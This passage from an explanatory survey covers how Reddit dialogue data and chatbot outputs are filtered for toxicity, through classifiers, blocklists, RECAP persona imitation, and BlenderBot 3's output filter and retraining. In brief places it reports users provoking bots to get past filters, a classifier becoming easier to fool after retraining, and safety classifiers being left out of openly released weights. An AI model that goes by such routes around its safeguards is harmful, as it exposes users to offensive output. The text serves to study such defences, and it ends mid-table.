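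However, Xu and colleagues note that standard classifiers learn to recognise basic toxicity but can still miss subtler offences. The 30 million misses would therefore be disproportionately subtle insults and stereotypes, and running the same classifier again would leave them all in place.

### Whole authors

Some users post many more insults than others. Since Pushshift records who wrote each comment, a developer can remove everything the worst offenders wrote, including insults that a classifier misses.

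An author's comment history also helps in judging whether a single comment is toxic. Kumar and colleagues hand-checked samples of 200 comments with high severe-toxicity scores. At a threshold of 0.8, 72% of the flagged comments were toxic if the author had ever posted a comment scoring above 0.9, compared with 29% for other authors.

Filtering by account is difficult because abusive users mostly write harmless comments. In Kumar and colleagues' data, accounts with at least one toxic comment made up 3.1% of all accounts but wrote 33.3% of all comments, and fewer than 3% of those comments were toxic. Removing all these accounts would discard a third of the corpus. Removing only the most abusive ones would keep more text but leave in most of the toxic comments, because 71% of them came from people who posted only a handful.

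Xu and colleagues removed all of a Reddit user's comments from the training data if the classifier flagged more than 12% of them. Someone with eight comments and one flag would be removed, while someone with 1,000 comments and 100 flags would stay, along with all 100 flagged comments. The rule removed 70% of the data, probably because classifiers flag so many Reddit comments. If this one flagged 16.5% of them, as the one in the team's test of human replies did, the average user would be over the limit.

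### Combining filters in GODEL and MPCHAT

Peng and colleagues used a blocklist, removed heavily downvoted replies, and excluded subreddits marked as not safe for work or banned by Reddit. Together, these filters left 25% of the data. GODEL was trained on the Reddit conversations collected for DialoGPT. If those 147 million conversations are the 25% that remained, the unfiltered set would have held almost 590 million.

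Peng and colleagues warn that the data still contains social bias and toxicity expressed without overtly offensive words, and that GODEL may produce harmful replies, especially when users provoke it. Adding more filters helps less if they all miss the same things. A politely worded stereotype that got upvotes in an ordinary subreddit would pass all three of GODEL's filters.

For *MPCHAT*, Ahn, Song and colleagues (2023) needed much less data. They collected 15,000 Reddit conversations and matched them with photos and sentences that users had posted about their own experiences, so that a model could learn to reply in keeping with a persona. They picked suitable subreddits by hand, mostly on topics such as photography, animals, plants and food, rather than excluding bad ones. They left out posts marked as over-18 and checked both the conversations and the persona sentences against an open-source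 profanity blocklist.

They also used a classifier to remove pornographic images, then checked the remaining 153,000 images by hand. They found only eight that were unsuitable for work, but removed several hundred more to protect people's privacy. Because this check did not cover the text, cleaning it still depended heavily on the blocklist and the choice of subreddits.

BlenderBot's training data is too large to check by hand. At 15 seconds per example, 1.5 billion examples would take one person 6.25 million hours, or more than 3,000 years of full-time work.

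### Hostile messages the model never sees

Removing hostile contexts leaves a model with no examples of how to answer hostility, and users are often hostile to chatbots. Xu and colleagues cite a study that found people used almost 30 times as much profanity with a chatbot as with another person. Other studies they cite suggest that one in ten conversations with a bot may include unprovoked abuse from the user.

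Researchers expect a model trained only on polite conversations to respond badly when a user's message contains an insult. Dialogue models often copy words from the user's message and tend to agree with it, so the model might repeat or endorse the insult. In earlier research, language models trained on cleaned text produced less toxic text unprompted, but certain prompts could still cause them to produce it.

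Kumar and colleagues found that Reddit users who received a toxic reply wrote back 47% of the time. Some of these answers are probably calm objections, which would be useful for a chatbot to learn. But many replies to offensive comments endorse them, as 42% did in ToxiChat. A filter that checks the context removes both kinds of reply, while one that checks only the reply, like DialoGPT's blocklist, keeps both unless they contain a listed phrase.

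A developer who wanted to keep only the objections would need a classifier that recognises agreement. Baheti and colleagues trained several, and the best had an F1 of only 0.46 for detecting agreement with the previous comment.

Xu and colleagues instead kept the hostile context and replaced the reply. In one example, a user writes "I hate everyone" and asks if that is acceptable, and the other speaker replies that they hate the user too. An ordinary filter would delete this example, but the team's method replaces the reply with a suggestion to talk about Party City, an American chain of party shops, instead. In one version, they replaced half of the flagged examples and deleted the rest, so that the model would not spend too much of its training learning to change the subject. A model trained this way sees hostile messages but learns to avoid them rather than object.

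### Filters in 55 technical reports

Developers of general language models face the same choices with much larger collections of web text. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and their training data, and sorted the methods for keeping out harmful text into eight kinds:

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only trusted collections | BERT, trained on Wikipedia and books |
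| Document seeding | Select web pages by a simple rule | OpenWebText, made of pages linked from Reddit with at least three upvotes |
| Quality filter | Keep pages that resemble trusted text | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that a classifier flags | OLMo |
| Rules | Remove text that contains listed words | T5 |
| Website blacklist | Remove everything from listed sites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Have people choose sources or label text | BLOOM |
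| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini |

The reports on ten other models, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no such method. The models' developers may have filtered the data without saying so. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers had become less open over time, and that recent reports often gave only a sentence or two on filtering. They think interest has shifted towards making models safer after pretraining. Llama 3's developers, for example, detected toxic text but did not remove it and instead used the information at a later stage.

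Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024: two blocklists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. They looked only at text that mentioned people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. The classifiers removed less than 1% of these mentions and the blocklists up to 4.2%, while the quality filters removed 11% to 45%.

The classifiers often disagreed. Profanity Check flagged 2,155 sentences, the classifier used for OLMo's training data flagged 2,649, and Perspective API flagged only 459. Profanity Check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that OLMo's classifier flagged, so the two agreed on about a quarter of the sentences that either flagged. Without human labels, the experiment cannot show which classifier was right, but a developer who switched from one to another would remove largely different text.

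The quality filters worked poorly as safety filters. One, which favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, removed 15% of all sentences but only about a tenth of those flagged by the blocklists or classifiers. The other, which favoured pages resembling OpenWebText, removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore raised the proportion of flagged sentences, and the OpenWebText filter raised it by about a quarter.

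## What filtering costs in persona and style

Deleting a user's offensive comments can leave gaps in the persona a model learns. Suppose the user from the earlier example, who distrusts landlords, has posted 100 comments, 15 of them about landlords. If a classifier flags ten of those 15 and nothing else, the remaining 90 comments still show that the user works nights, has two sons and writes in lower case. But a model trained on them would learn to imitate someone who seldom mentions landlords and never loses their temper over them.

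The main argument for keeping offensive conversations in the training data is that some people swear, pick fights and hold opinions that others find offensive, and a convincing imitation of them has to do the same at least some of the time. Few people are equally angry about everything, so a filter removes more of what a person wrote on some topics than on others. Removing everything such people wrote avoids these gaps, but then the model learns nothing from them.

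Liu, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *RECAP*, built a dialogue model that imitates individual Reddit users. They left biased and offensive conversations in the training data to keep as much of each user's persona and style as possible. For real-world use, however, they recommended either filtering the training data or checking the model's replies.

### How RECAP imitates a user

RECAP works from a user's past conversations, H, rather than from a written description. The probability of a reply r in a context c becomes

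$$p(r\mid c,H)=\prod_{i=1}^{|r|}p(r_i\mid c,r_{<i},H)$$

This is the same product of token probabilities as DialoGPT's, except that each token now also depends on the history. A history can run to 100 conversations, too many to use for every reply, so RECAP picks out ten past replies and condenses them:

1. A language model called RoBERTa turns each past context and each past reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text.
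2. A second network reads these vectors in order, along with the current context, and predicts the vector of the user's next reply.
3. RECAP retrieves the ten past replies whose vectors are closest to the prediction.
4. A third network, the prefix encoder, condenses the ten replies into a prefix of 30 vectors, giving more weight to whatever bears on the current context.
5. DialoGPT receives the prefix at every layer, in front of its own internal representation of the conversation, and writes the reply.

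Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The team built one version that retrieves a user's past comments by style and another that retrieves them by meaning. The style version uses a model designed to represent how a text is written, regardless of its subject. In the thread about the barking dog, it might retrieve a user's short, irritable replies on any topic, while the meaning version might retrieve their earlier comments about dogs or neighbours. A mixed version takes half its replies from each.

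Liu and colleagues picked 115,000 users at random from Pushshift data for August 2019 to June 2021, after DialoGPT's training data ends. For each user, they kept the 100 most recent conversations as history and the ten most recent for training the generator. They trained RECAP on 100,000 of the users and tested it on 10,000 others, so it had to imitate people who were not in its training data.

### What the history added

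The team measured style in two main ways. The first, style similarity, is the cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, between the style vectors of the generated reply and the user's real reply. The second, an authorship test, compares a generated reply with two real comments, one by the same user in a different subreddit and one by someone else in the same subreddit. The model passes if its reply is closer in style to the same user's comment. Random guessing would pass 50% of the time. Because the same user's comment comes from a different subreddit, a model can't pass just by staying on topic.

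Two people also rated 100 replies from each model. They read five real comments by the user, then scored the reply from 1 to 3 on how much it seemed to come from the same person.

| Model | Style similarity | Authorship test | Persona rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 22.15 | 51.1% | 1.58 |
| DialoGPT with the ten latest replies added to its input | 40.66 | 64.0% | 1.84 |
| RECAP, retrieving by meaning | 39.65 | 64.0% | 1.92 |
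| RECAP, mixed | 40.74 | 64.2% | 2.00 |
| RECAP, retrieving by style | 41.40 | 64.1% | 2.03 |
| The user's real replies | – | 66.2% | 2.47 |

Showing DialoGPT the user's latest replies raised measured style similarity by 18.5 points, and RECAP's retrieval and prefix encoder added less than one more point. The benefit was clearer in the human ratings, where the style version closed about half the gap between plain DialoGPT and the real user. The two raters agreed fairly well, but one was an author of the paper and the other was a friend of an author. The team also trained and tested each model only once.

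Liu and colleagues also checked three writing habits: whether a reply ends with a punctuation mark, whether it uses "didn't" or "didnt", and whether it is all in lower case. Most versions of RECAP matched the user on these more often than the simpler models did. These habits don't depend on offensive content, so a filter could remove a user's most offensive comments and still leave plenty of evidence of how they write.

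### The comparison RECAP left out

These results show the value of a user's history, but not the value of the offensive comments in it, because the team trained every model in the table, including plain DialoGPT, on the same unfiltered conversations. To measure what filtering loses, they would have had to train a second RECAP on filtered conversations and compare the two on the same test users. They would also have needed separate scores for users with many flagged comments. Users who are never rude would lose only comments flagged by mistake, so an average over all users could hide a large loss for a few.

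RECAP's generator, DialoGPT, had learned from 147 million filtered conversations before RECAP's training added at most a million unfiltered examples. So a model that starts from filtered data can still learn to imitate individual Reddit users fairly well. This doesn't prove that filtering is harmless, because the later training may have restored some of what the first filter removed.

Xu and colleagues trained models on filtered data and found that these models predicted polite conversations between crowdworkers about as well as an unfiltered one. But one would least expect filtering to hurt performance on polite conversations, and the researchers did not test how well the models imitated particular Reddit users.

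### Offence that comes in with the history

RECAP reads ten of the user's past replies every time it writes a new one. A filter on the training data does not touch them. If a classifier flags a share b of a user's replies, and RECAP picked ten at random, the chance of at least one flagged reply among them would be

$$1-(1-b)^{10}$$

Xu and colleagues' classifier flagged 16.5% of human replies, and at that rate the chance is about 84%. Kumar and colleagues found 0.8% with their stricter definition, which lowers the chance to about 8%. Individual users will be well above or below these figures, and retrieval is not random. In a heated thread, the style version may predict a heated reply and so retrieve the angriest things the user has written.

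Experiments suggest that showing a model a user's posting history can make it more offensive. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 people who posted on X, formerly Twitter, about the 2024 US presidential election. Each model answered the same tweets as the real user, knowing only the user's political leaning in one condition and seeing their nickname, profile and a sample of past tweets in the other.

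When given users' tweets, the models came closer to the users' politics and vocabulary, but their replies also became more toxic and more extreme. When DeepSeek imitated Republican-leaning users, the share of its replies that leaned Republican rose from about 45% to 95%. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. Nudo and colleagues call this generative exaggeration, because the models picked up a person's most noticeable traits and exaggerated them. People who argue about elections on X are probably an extreme case, but models might also exaggerate the traits of a Reddit user with strong opinions and a bad temper.

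A developer could replace a user's comment history with a short description, such as "distrusts landlords", which keeps the opinion and leaves out the insults. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, using comments from X and a news site. Models given up to 30 of a user's past exchanges imitated that user more faithfully than models given a biography that another model had written from the same comments.

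Their examples also show that a model can be ruder than the person it imitates. When a post called Skittles "woke", one user replied that they never really liked the sweets anyway. Llama 3.1, given a biography and the user's history, responded with an obscenity and called the other person a total loser. After fine-tuning on other users' replies, it wrote something very close to the real reply. But when someone complained about a pointless meeting, the fine-tuned model told them to be grateful for having a job, whereas the real user had laughed and sympathised.

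Filtering the comment history as well would keep offensive and biased comments away from the model, but it would create the gaps in persona that RECAP's developers wanted to avoid. An output filter leaves the history intact, though replacing a blocked reply with a stock apology also breaks character.

### Tone as a setting

How much style a filter removes depends on how closely tone and offence are linked. In an experiment that gives some idea of this, Xu and colleagues used a classifier to label training replies with one of 215 styles, such as "calm" or "cruel", and trained a 400-million-parameter model on Reddit conversations with the labels attached to the context. When generating replies, they set the label to the style they wanted. Because the model had learned from all the styles, this changed its tone without removing any training data.

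| Style label | Replies flagged as offensive | Replies with a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Casual | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Cheerful | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Neutral | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Formal | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Relaxed | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| No label | 16.1% | 4.2% |
| Angry | 65.7% | 55.8% |
| Hostile | 81.4% | 39.1% |
| Cruel | 85.9% | 37.2% |

Casual replies were flagged slightly less often than formal ones, so a developer who wants a chatbot with Reddit's relaxed manner does not seem to need much offensive content. Imitating a hostile person is harder, because deleting flagged replies would remove most examples of that tone. Part of the link between hostility and flagging is true by definition, since classifiers for cruelty and for offence detect much the same thing.

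The last column shows that a blocklist and a classifier would remove different styles of reply. The angry replies contained the most listed words, but the classifier flagged the cruel ones more often. It flagged at least 48.7% of the cruel replies even though they contained no listed word. A blocklist would therefore remove more replies from people who swear when they are angry than from people who are cruel in clean language.

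Xu and colleagues also tested the model on 180 conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot say something offensive. Human judges found 60.0% of the replies acceptable with the "calm" label, 62.2% with no label and 21.1% with "hostile". The first two results differ by four conversations, so the calm label apparently made no difference. The labels are also much coarser than a personal style, since two calm people can still differ in their spelling, jokes and favourite phrases.

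### The same person in different subreddits

Someone who is hostile in one community may be pleasant in another. In *Predictively Combatting Toxicity in Health-related Online Discussions through Machine Learning*, Paz-Ruza, Alonso-Betanzos and colleagues (2025) collected comments from 331 subreddits by 25,893 users who had posted in a coronavirus subreddit in March 2021. They averaged the toxicity of each user's comments within each subreddit. The averages clustered near 0 and 1, which suggests that a user is usually either toxic or not in a given subreddit.

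This probably overstates how consistent people are. The data contains 625,673 comments for 175,531 user-subreddit pairs, or about 3.6 per pair, and a user with only one comment in a subreddit is bound to look consistent there. Paz-Ruza and colleagues also cite earlier research in which more than 80% of users varied in toxicity between subreddits.

The paper's predictions also show clearly that the community matters as well as the person. A simple method that guessed at random, in proportion to a user's record in other subreddits, caught only 24% of the toxic pairs, though a method that made better use of that record might have done better. A model that learned patterns for both users and subreddits caught 85%, while wrongly flagging 19% of the non-toxic pairs.

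Filtering the training data can leave larger gaps in a persona when a user's hostility depends on the subreddit. If a user who distrusts landlords is reliably abusive in a housing subreddit and friendly in one for parents, deleting the abusive comments could remove almost everything they wrote about housing and leave only what they wrote as a parent. Keeping the housing comments and labeling them by subreddit might let a model learn when this person is hostile, as well as how.

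### Rewriting instead of deleting

Some offensive comments contain an opinion worth keeping. For *APPDIA*, Atwell, Hassan and Alikhani (2022) collected comments that moderators had removed from 14 subreddits about politics, personal views, general questions and gender rights. More than 60% of the removed comments they first looked at may not have been offensive, since moderators also remove comments for other reasons. BlenderBot's developers dropped every removed comment and all the replies below it, so they may have discarded inoffensive comments too.

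The team used a classifier to select 5,800 offensive comments, and three sociolinguists rewrote about 2,000 of them to remove the offence while keeping the point. They skipped comments that were already harmless or that they could not clean up without changing the intent. Where possible they changed a word or two, and otherwise they paraphrased. In one comment, a user told someone, with an expletive, that they couldn't do anything because they were an idiot. The rewrite ends "because you're not competent", which keeps the opinion but is too formal for a Reddit argument.

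Atwell and colleagues then trained models to do the rewriting. They measured overlap with the original comment with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared words and phrases, and used their classifier to check whether the rewrite was still offensive.

| Rewriter | Judged inoffensive | Overlap with original |
|---|---|---|
| Sociolinguists | 68% | 60.1 |
| BART | 44.7% | 76.2 |
| T5 | 51.3% | 74.8 |
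| DialoGPT | 66.3% | 45.3 |
| DialoGPT with discourse labels | 67.7% | 49.6 |

BART and T5, two general language models, kept more of the wording but often left the offence in. DialoGPT removed nearly as much offence as the experts but changed more of the text. The team improved it by adding labels for how the parts of a comment relate to one another and to the comment it answers. In 100 comparisons, an expert thought this version preserved the meaning better 48 times and the version without labels 36 times. The classifier was not very reliable. For example, it flagged a sentence saying that a rape victim should not be blamed, so the experts' true success rate was probably higher than 68%.

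In one test, plain DialoGPT turned a complaint about Republicans into a complaint about Democrats. For a model meant to imitate someone, that is worse than losing the comment, because it gives the person an opinion they don't hold. Another comment, which called someone soft in crude terms, became "Youre being so rude", which kept the original's missing apostrophe but changed its meaning.

Atwell and colleagues wanted to help moderators and did not train a chatbot on the rewritten comments. Rewriting would probably better suit a developer who wants to preserve users' opinions than one who wants to preserve their style. It also cannot save comments that are only insults.

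### What simulators of Reddit users report

Recent models can fail to reproduce a user's hostility even when the user's comment history is left unchanged. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) gave GPT-4 the 2015 comments of real users from two subreddits, one supporting Donald Trump and one supporting Hillary Clinton. They then had it write comments as those users in particular 2016 threads where the users had posted.

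In Cirulli and colleagues' study, GPT-4 classified at most about 1% of its own comments as violent. It wrote almost no comments opposing the subreddit's candidate, although 22.3% of the user histories in the Trump subreddit and 11.0% in the Clinton one did. Even when the researchers invented a history full of attacks on the candidate, fewer than 30% of the resulting comments were critical. They attribute this to GPT-4's training as a helpful assistant. If they are right, restoring offensive comments to the pretraining data would do little to make such a model sound like these users.

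Kang and colleagues test the effect of post-training more cleanly by comparing pretrained models with their own post-trained versions, so any difference must come from post-training. Their measure, MAUVE, is 1 when a set of generated replies covers the same range as a set of human ones. The larger pretrained models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and two collections of chatbot conversations, and their post-trained versions scored substantially lower. MAUVE measures overall resemblance, so it does not show how much of the drop came from losing hostility and how much from losing ordinary variety.

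Toxicity seems to be part of what distinguishes human replies from models' imitations. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, including 492 people from r/politics. On all three sites, a toxicity score was among the most useful clues for telling the models' replies from human ones, but this doesn't show whether the models were too polite or too rude. The researchers also found that examples of a user's writing made the imitations slightly more convincing, while fine-tuning and written personas either didn't help or made the replies easier to spot.

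A simulation can also roughly match a forum's overall toxicity but distribute it wrongly between posts and comments. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated technology forum with the real one on Voat, a site much like Reddit. On a scale from 0 to 1, average toxicity was fairly similar, at 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on Voat. But the simulated comments were less toxic than the real ones (0.161 against 0.189), and the simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic (0.116 against 0.031). A filter tuned to match the overall average would correct neither error.

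Ghaffari and colleagues excluded subreddits marked as not safe for work when they built RedditPersona, but they did not measure toxicity in the output, so their results cannot show what was lost by excluding those subreddits. They found that two kinds of fidelity can conflict. Of the five ways they tried of grouping users, grouping by subreddit produced the replies that were easiest to trace to the right community, but those replies had the lowest MAUVE score, 0.079, compared with 0.205 for grouping by topic.

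Some researchers need simulated users to be offensive. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) describes COSMOS, a simulator for testing how moderation affects a community. It can't do this if no simulated user breaks the rules, so its developers checked that their prompts led to a reasonable number of toxic posts without encouraging or discouraging toxicity. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) warns that its simulated user, built on a pretrained version of Llama 3, may be more prone to toxic language than a post-trained model.

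Kang and colleagues also think harmful output may be part of realism, for instance in moderation research, where the text goes to another model or a study and no member of the public has to read it. They suggest telling the assistant that picks among the candidate replies to reject harmful ones if real people were to share a forum with the simulated users.

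## Filtering what the model says

How well an output filter works depends on how accurately its classifier identifies offensive or biased content in a live conversation, and on what the user gets when the filter blocks a reply.

### From the user's message to the reply

BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022, had a fairly complete filter of this kind. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, describe how it worked:

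1. The user sends a message. A classifier and a list of unsafe keywords check it, while separate rules look for subjects such as self-harm and Covid, which have prepared answers.
2. If the classifier or the list flags the message, the bot changes the subject.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a reply.
4. The classifier reads the reply along with the conversation so far, and the keyword list checks it too.
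5. If both pass the reply, the user sees it. If either flags it, the bot changes the subject.
6. The user can mark any reply as rude or inappropriate, which gives the developers examples of what the filter missed.

If a user writes the insult from the thread about the barking dog and the model answers "Exactly", a classifier that reads both turns may catch the reply. But it may also flag "That's a bit harsh" because of the rude words in the user's message. BlenderBot 3 checks the user's message first, and would probably have changed the subject before the model could reply. Shuster and colleagues wanted to keep the bot out of difficult conversations, but this also prevented it from objecting to an insult, even if the model would have produced a good objection.

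### What the user sees instead

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of fallback reply. One was a stock sentence that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the user for talking. The other offered to talk about something else and named a topic picked at random from 1,087 considered safe. Either reply then became part of the chat history, giving the model context for the user's response.

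A third option is resampling, which means drawing another reply from the model until one passes. Let p(r | c) be the probability of reply r in context c, and let P be the total probability of all the replies that would pass. With a fallback reply, the user sees a stock sentence or a change of subject with probability 1 − P. With resampling, each reply that passes becomes a little more likely:

$$q(r\mid c)=\frac{p(r\mid c)}{P}$$

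Neither method changes the relative odds of the replies that pass. If one harmless joke was twice as likely as another before filtering, it is still twice as likely afterward.

The three options affect a persona differently. If the model is imitating the user who distrusts landlords and writes in lower case, a stock apology makes them sound like customer service, and a random topic makes them change the subject in the middle of an argument about rent. Resampling keeps the lower case and the distrust of landlords, and removes only the wordings that the classifier flags.

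But resampling works poorly for a hostile persona. When Xu and colleagues set their model's style label to "cruel", the classifier flagged 85.9% of its replies. At that rate, a fallback reply would replace about six of every seven turns, and resampling would need about seven drafts for each reply shown. The drafts that passed would be the mildest, or those whose cruelty the classifier missed. Sometimes every draft will fail, so a developer who resamples still needs to limit the number of tries and then show a fallback reply.

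### One filter over 30 replies

Take a chatbot that writes 30 replies in a chat, with a 10% chance that any one of them is offensive. The classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the bot gives a fallback reply whenever the classifier flags something. Each turn then has a 2% chance of showing the user an offensive reply (0.1 × 0.2) and a 1.8% chance of blocking a harmless one (0.9 × 0.02). If the turns are independent, an event with probability q per turn happens at least once in the chat with probability

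$$1-(1-q)^{30}$$

This gives 45% for an offensive reply and 42% for a blocked harmless one. The table compares this with some alternatives.

| Filter | Chats with an offensive reply | Chats with a harmless reply blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0% |
| 80% recall, 2% false positives, fallback reply | 45% | 42% |
| Same classifier, resampling | 49% | The user notices only a delay |
| 95% recall, 10% false positives, fallback reply | 14% | 94% |

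Resampling lets slightly more offensive content through because each new draft is another chance for the classifier to miss something. If the filter also checks the user's messages, as BlenderBot 3's did, there are twice as many chances for it to interrupt. With the first classifier and 30 harmless messages from the user, 68% of chats would be needlessly interrupted at least once.

Whether the stricter filter is better depends on how much worse an offensive reply is than a needless interruption. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a comparison of models used as moderators, writes the average cost of a filter's mistakes as

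$$(1-\pi)\,F+\pi\lambda M$$

where π is the share of harmful texts, F the false-positive rate, M the share of harmful texts missed, and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. With 10% of replies offensive, the stricter filter in the table is the better choice only if an offensive reply is at least 4.8 times as bad as a needless interruption. If just 1% are offensive, it has to be about 53 times as bad. So as a model gets safer, a developer has more reason to loosen the filter.

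Turns in a real chat are not independent, because offensive replies tend to cluster in chats where the user is provoking the bot. Fewer chats will therefore contain any than the table suggests, but the ones that do will contain more. A rate of 10% is high for ordinary conversation, although Xu and colleagues' classifier flagged about that share of BlenderBot's replies to Reddit threads.

### What a separate filter makes easier, and what it costs

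A developer can replace the classifier without retraining the dialogue model, which matters when the model has 175 billion parameters. Filtering the output also doesn't limit what the model itself can generate, so a research team could use it unfiltered to simulate an angry forum while a public website uses the same model with a filter.

One disadvantage of filtering the output is that the developer has to run a second model, and the user has to wait for it. A filter that judges whole replies also prevents the chatbot from showing each word as it writes it.

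*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for several guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers for other models. On one data-centre graphics chip, the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard took 423 to 486 milliseconds per check, depending on the length of the text. Google's ShieldGemma is larger, at 27 billion parameters, but took 85 to 314 milliseconds because it answers with a single yes or no. At Qwen3Guard's speed, checking both the message and the reply adds almost a second to each turn, and checking seven drafts one after another takes about three seconds.

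Zaratiana and colleagues' own model has only 0.3 billion parameters and took 26 to 73 milliseconds. It was almost as accurate as Qwen3Guard on four sets of model replies, with an average F1 of 82.7 compared with 84.1 (on a scale of 0 to 100). But on XSTest, which includes harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones, it scored 74.3 against 92.1. The researchers work for the company that developed the model, and acknowledge that surface cues sometimes mislead it.

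A filter also offers no protection if someone runs the model without it. Xu and colleagues pointed out that anyone who downloads the weights of an openly released model can leave out the safety classifier. Meta, for example, released the two smaller versions of BlenderBot 3 openly. *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser, 2024) adds that safety layers leave the toxicity in the model's weights, and that toxicity detectors have their own biases and most ignore the conversation history.

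Researchers instead used detectors to train a small version of BlenderBot. The model answered messages chosen to provoke toxic replies, and two detectors scored each reply without its context. If neither found toxicity, a third scored the reply in context. The training rewarded low toxicity and penalised drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. Toxic replies fell from 24% to 5%. The protection is stored in the weights, so it stays with the model, but developers have to train the model again to correct the detectors' mistakes.

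### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

Shuster and colleagues chose a separate classifier for BlenderBot 3 because earlier tests had found this safer than training the model to change the subject by itself, and no less interesting to users. Without the classifier, automatic detectors flagged 1.1% of the largest model's replies to safe messages and 27.8% of its replies to unsafe messages meant to provoke it.

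At first, the filter seemed to work very well. In a small trial, users recruited through advertisements marked only 0.16% of the largest model's 9,197 replies as rude or inappropriate.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, then studied 227,637 chats from the first three and a half months after launch. They counted a chat as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of the chats met that definition. For a sample of messages, they had three crowdworkers judge each one and took the majority judgment.

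| | Standard chats | Adversarial chats |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot's replies judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |

The bot was inappropriate much less often than the people talking to it, but all of its inappropriate replies had passed the filter. At the overall rate of 1.1%, about 30,000 of the bot's 2.76 million replies would be inappropriate. Standard chats had about 12 bot replies each and adversarial ones about 13. If turns are again treated as independent, about 7% of standard chats and 27% of adversarial ones would contain at least one inappropriate reply.

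User reports were an unreliable way to find inappropriate replies, because users missed most of them and reported many good replies. Users marked only 0.1% of replies as inappropriate, about a tenth of the crowdworkers' rate. When crowdworkers reviewed 2,272 of the replies that users had reported, they rated 46% as good.

### Retraining the filter, then the model

For BB3x, BlenderBot 3's successor, the team first added crowdworkers' labels from real chats to the classifier's training data. Its F1 for unsafe messages in those chats rose from 51.4 to 98.4. The 51.4 understates the old classifier's performance, because every unsafe bot reply in the data was one it had missed. The 98.4 was measured on chats from the same public website, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle what new users might try.

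After retraining on real chats, the classifier scored about the same on three older test sets, but its F1 fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on a fourth, made up of messages that crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier. The retraining apparently made it more vulnerable to deliberate tricks.

The team then tried to make the dialogue model itself safer by using unsafe replies as negative examples. Cringe loss, the method they used here, does the opposite of ordinary training and makes chosen replies less likely. For each token in a bad reply, it samples another token that the model considers likely at that point, and compares the scores the model gives the two. With s⁻ as the bad token's score and s⁺ as the alternative's, the loss is

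$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when the alternative's score is three points higher. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the bad token's score below the alternative's.

The comparison covered several versions of the 3-billion-parameter model. All had already been trained on chats in which a second classifier, itself trained mostly on people's ratings, had labelled each reply good or bad. This training had not made the model safer. In the most hostile chats, the share of its replies that were safe fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The table shows the effect of further training.

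| Further training | Replies rated good | Safe in ordinary chats | Safe in the most hostile chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Unsafe replies as negative examples | 71.3% | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| One stock reply in unsafe contexts | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied stock replies that name the topic | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Varied stock replies, also used as negative examples in safe contexts | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
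| The same, plus unsafe replies as negative examples | 88.8% | 100% | 99.8% |

Training on negative examples alone failed. The model often became incoherent, probably because it had learned what to avoid but not what to say instead. Training it to give a single stock reply made it safe but almost useless, since it gave that reply in harmless chats too. Training worked best when the model learned both when to change the subject and when not to.

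The retrained classifier that picked the unsafe examples for training also produced the safety scores, and it counts a stock reply as safe. A score of 99.8% therefore partly measures how reliably the model changes the subject. This training weakens the persona, as an output filter would, but the protection remains when someone runs the model's weights without a separate filter.

For the full-size model, the team used both classifiers to label replies as good or bad and trained the model on them in three rounds. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BB3x's replies as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and 0.4% as inappropriate, down from 1.3%. In a further public test, users marked 0.07% of BB3x's replies as inappropriate and 0.15% of BlenderBot 3's, a difference of only a few replies. Both models ran behind the retrained classifier in that test, so BlenderBot 3 had a better filter than before, though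 the model itself had not been retrained.

### Do users mind the filter?

Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with invented characters, tested whether a filter would drive its users away. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) assigned separate groups of new users to five versions of a 6-billion-parameter model and measured how many came back after 30 days.

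The models were trained on novels rather than Reddit. Three were also trained on replies that Chai's users had rewritten, either all of them or only those that OpenAI's moderation tool classified as safe. Each model's safety score is 100% minus the average toxicity that a different classifier gave to 10,000 of its replies.

| Model | Safety score | Increase in users returning |
|---|---|---|
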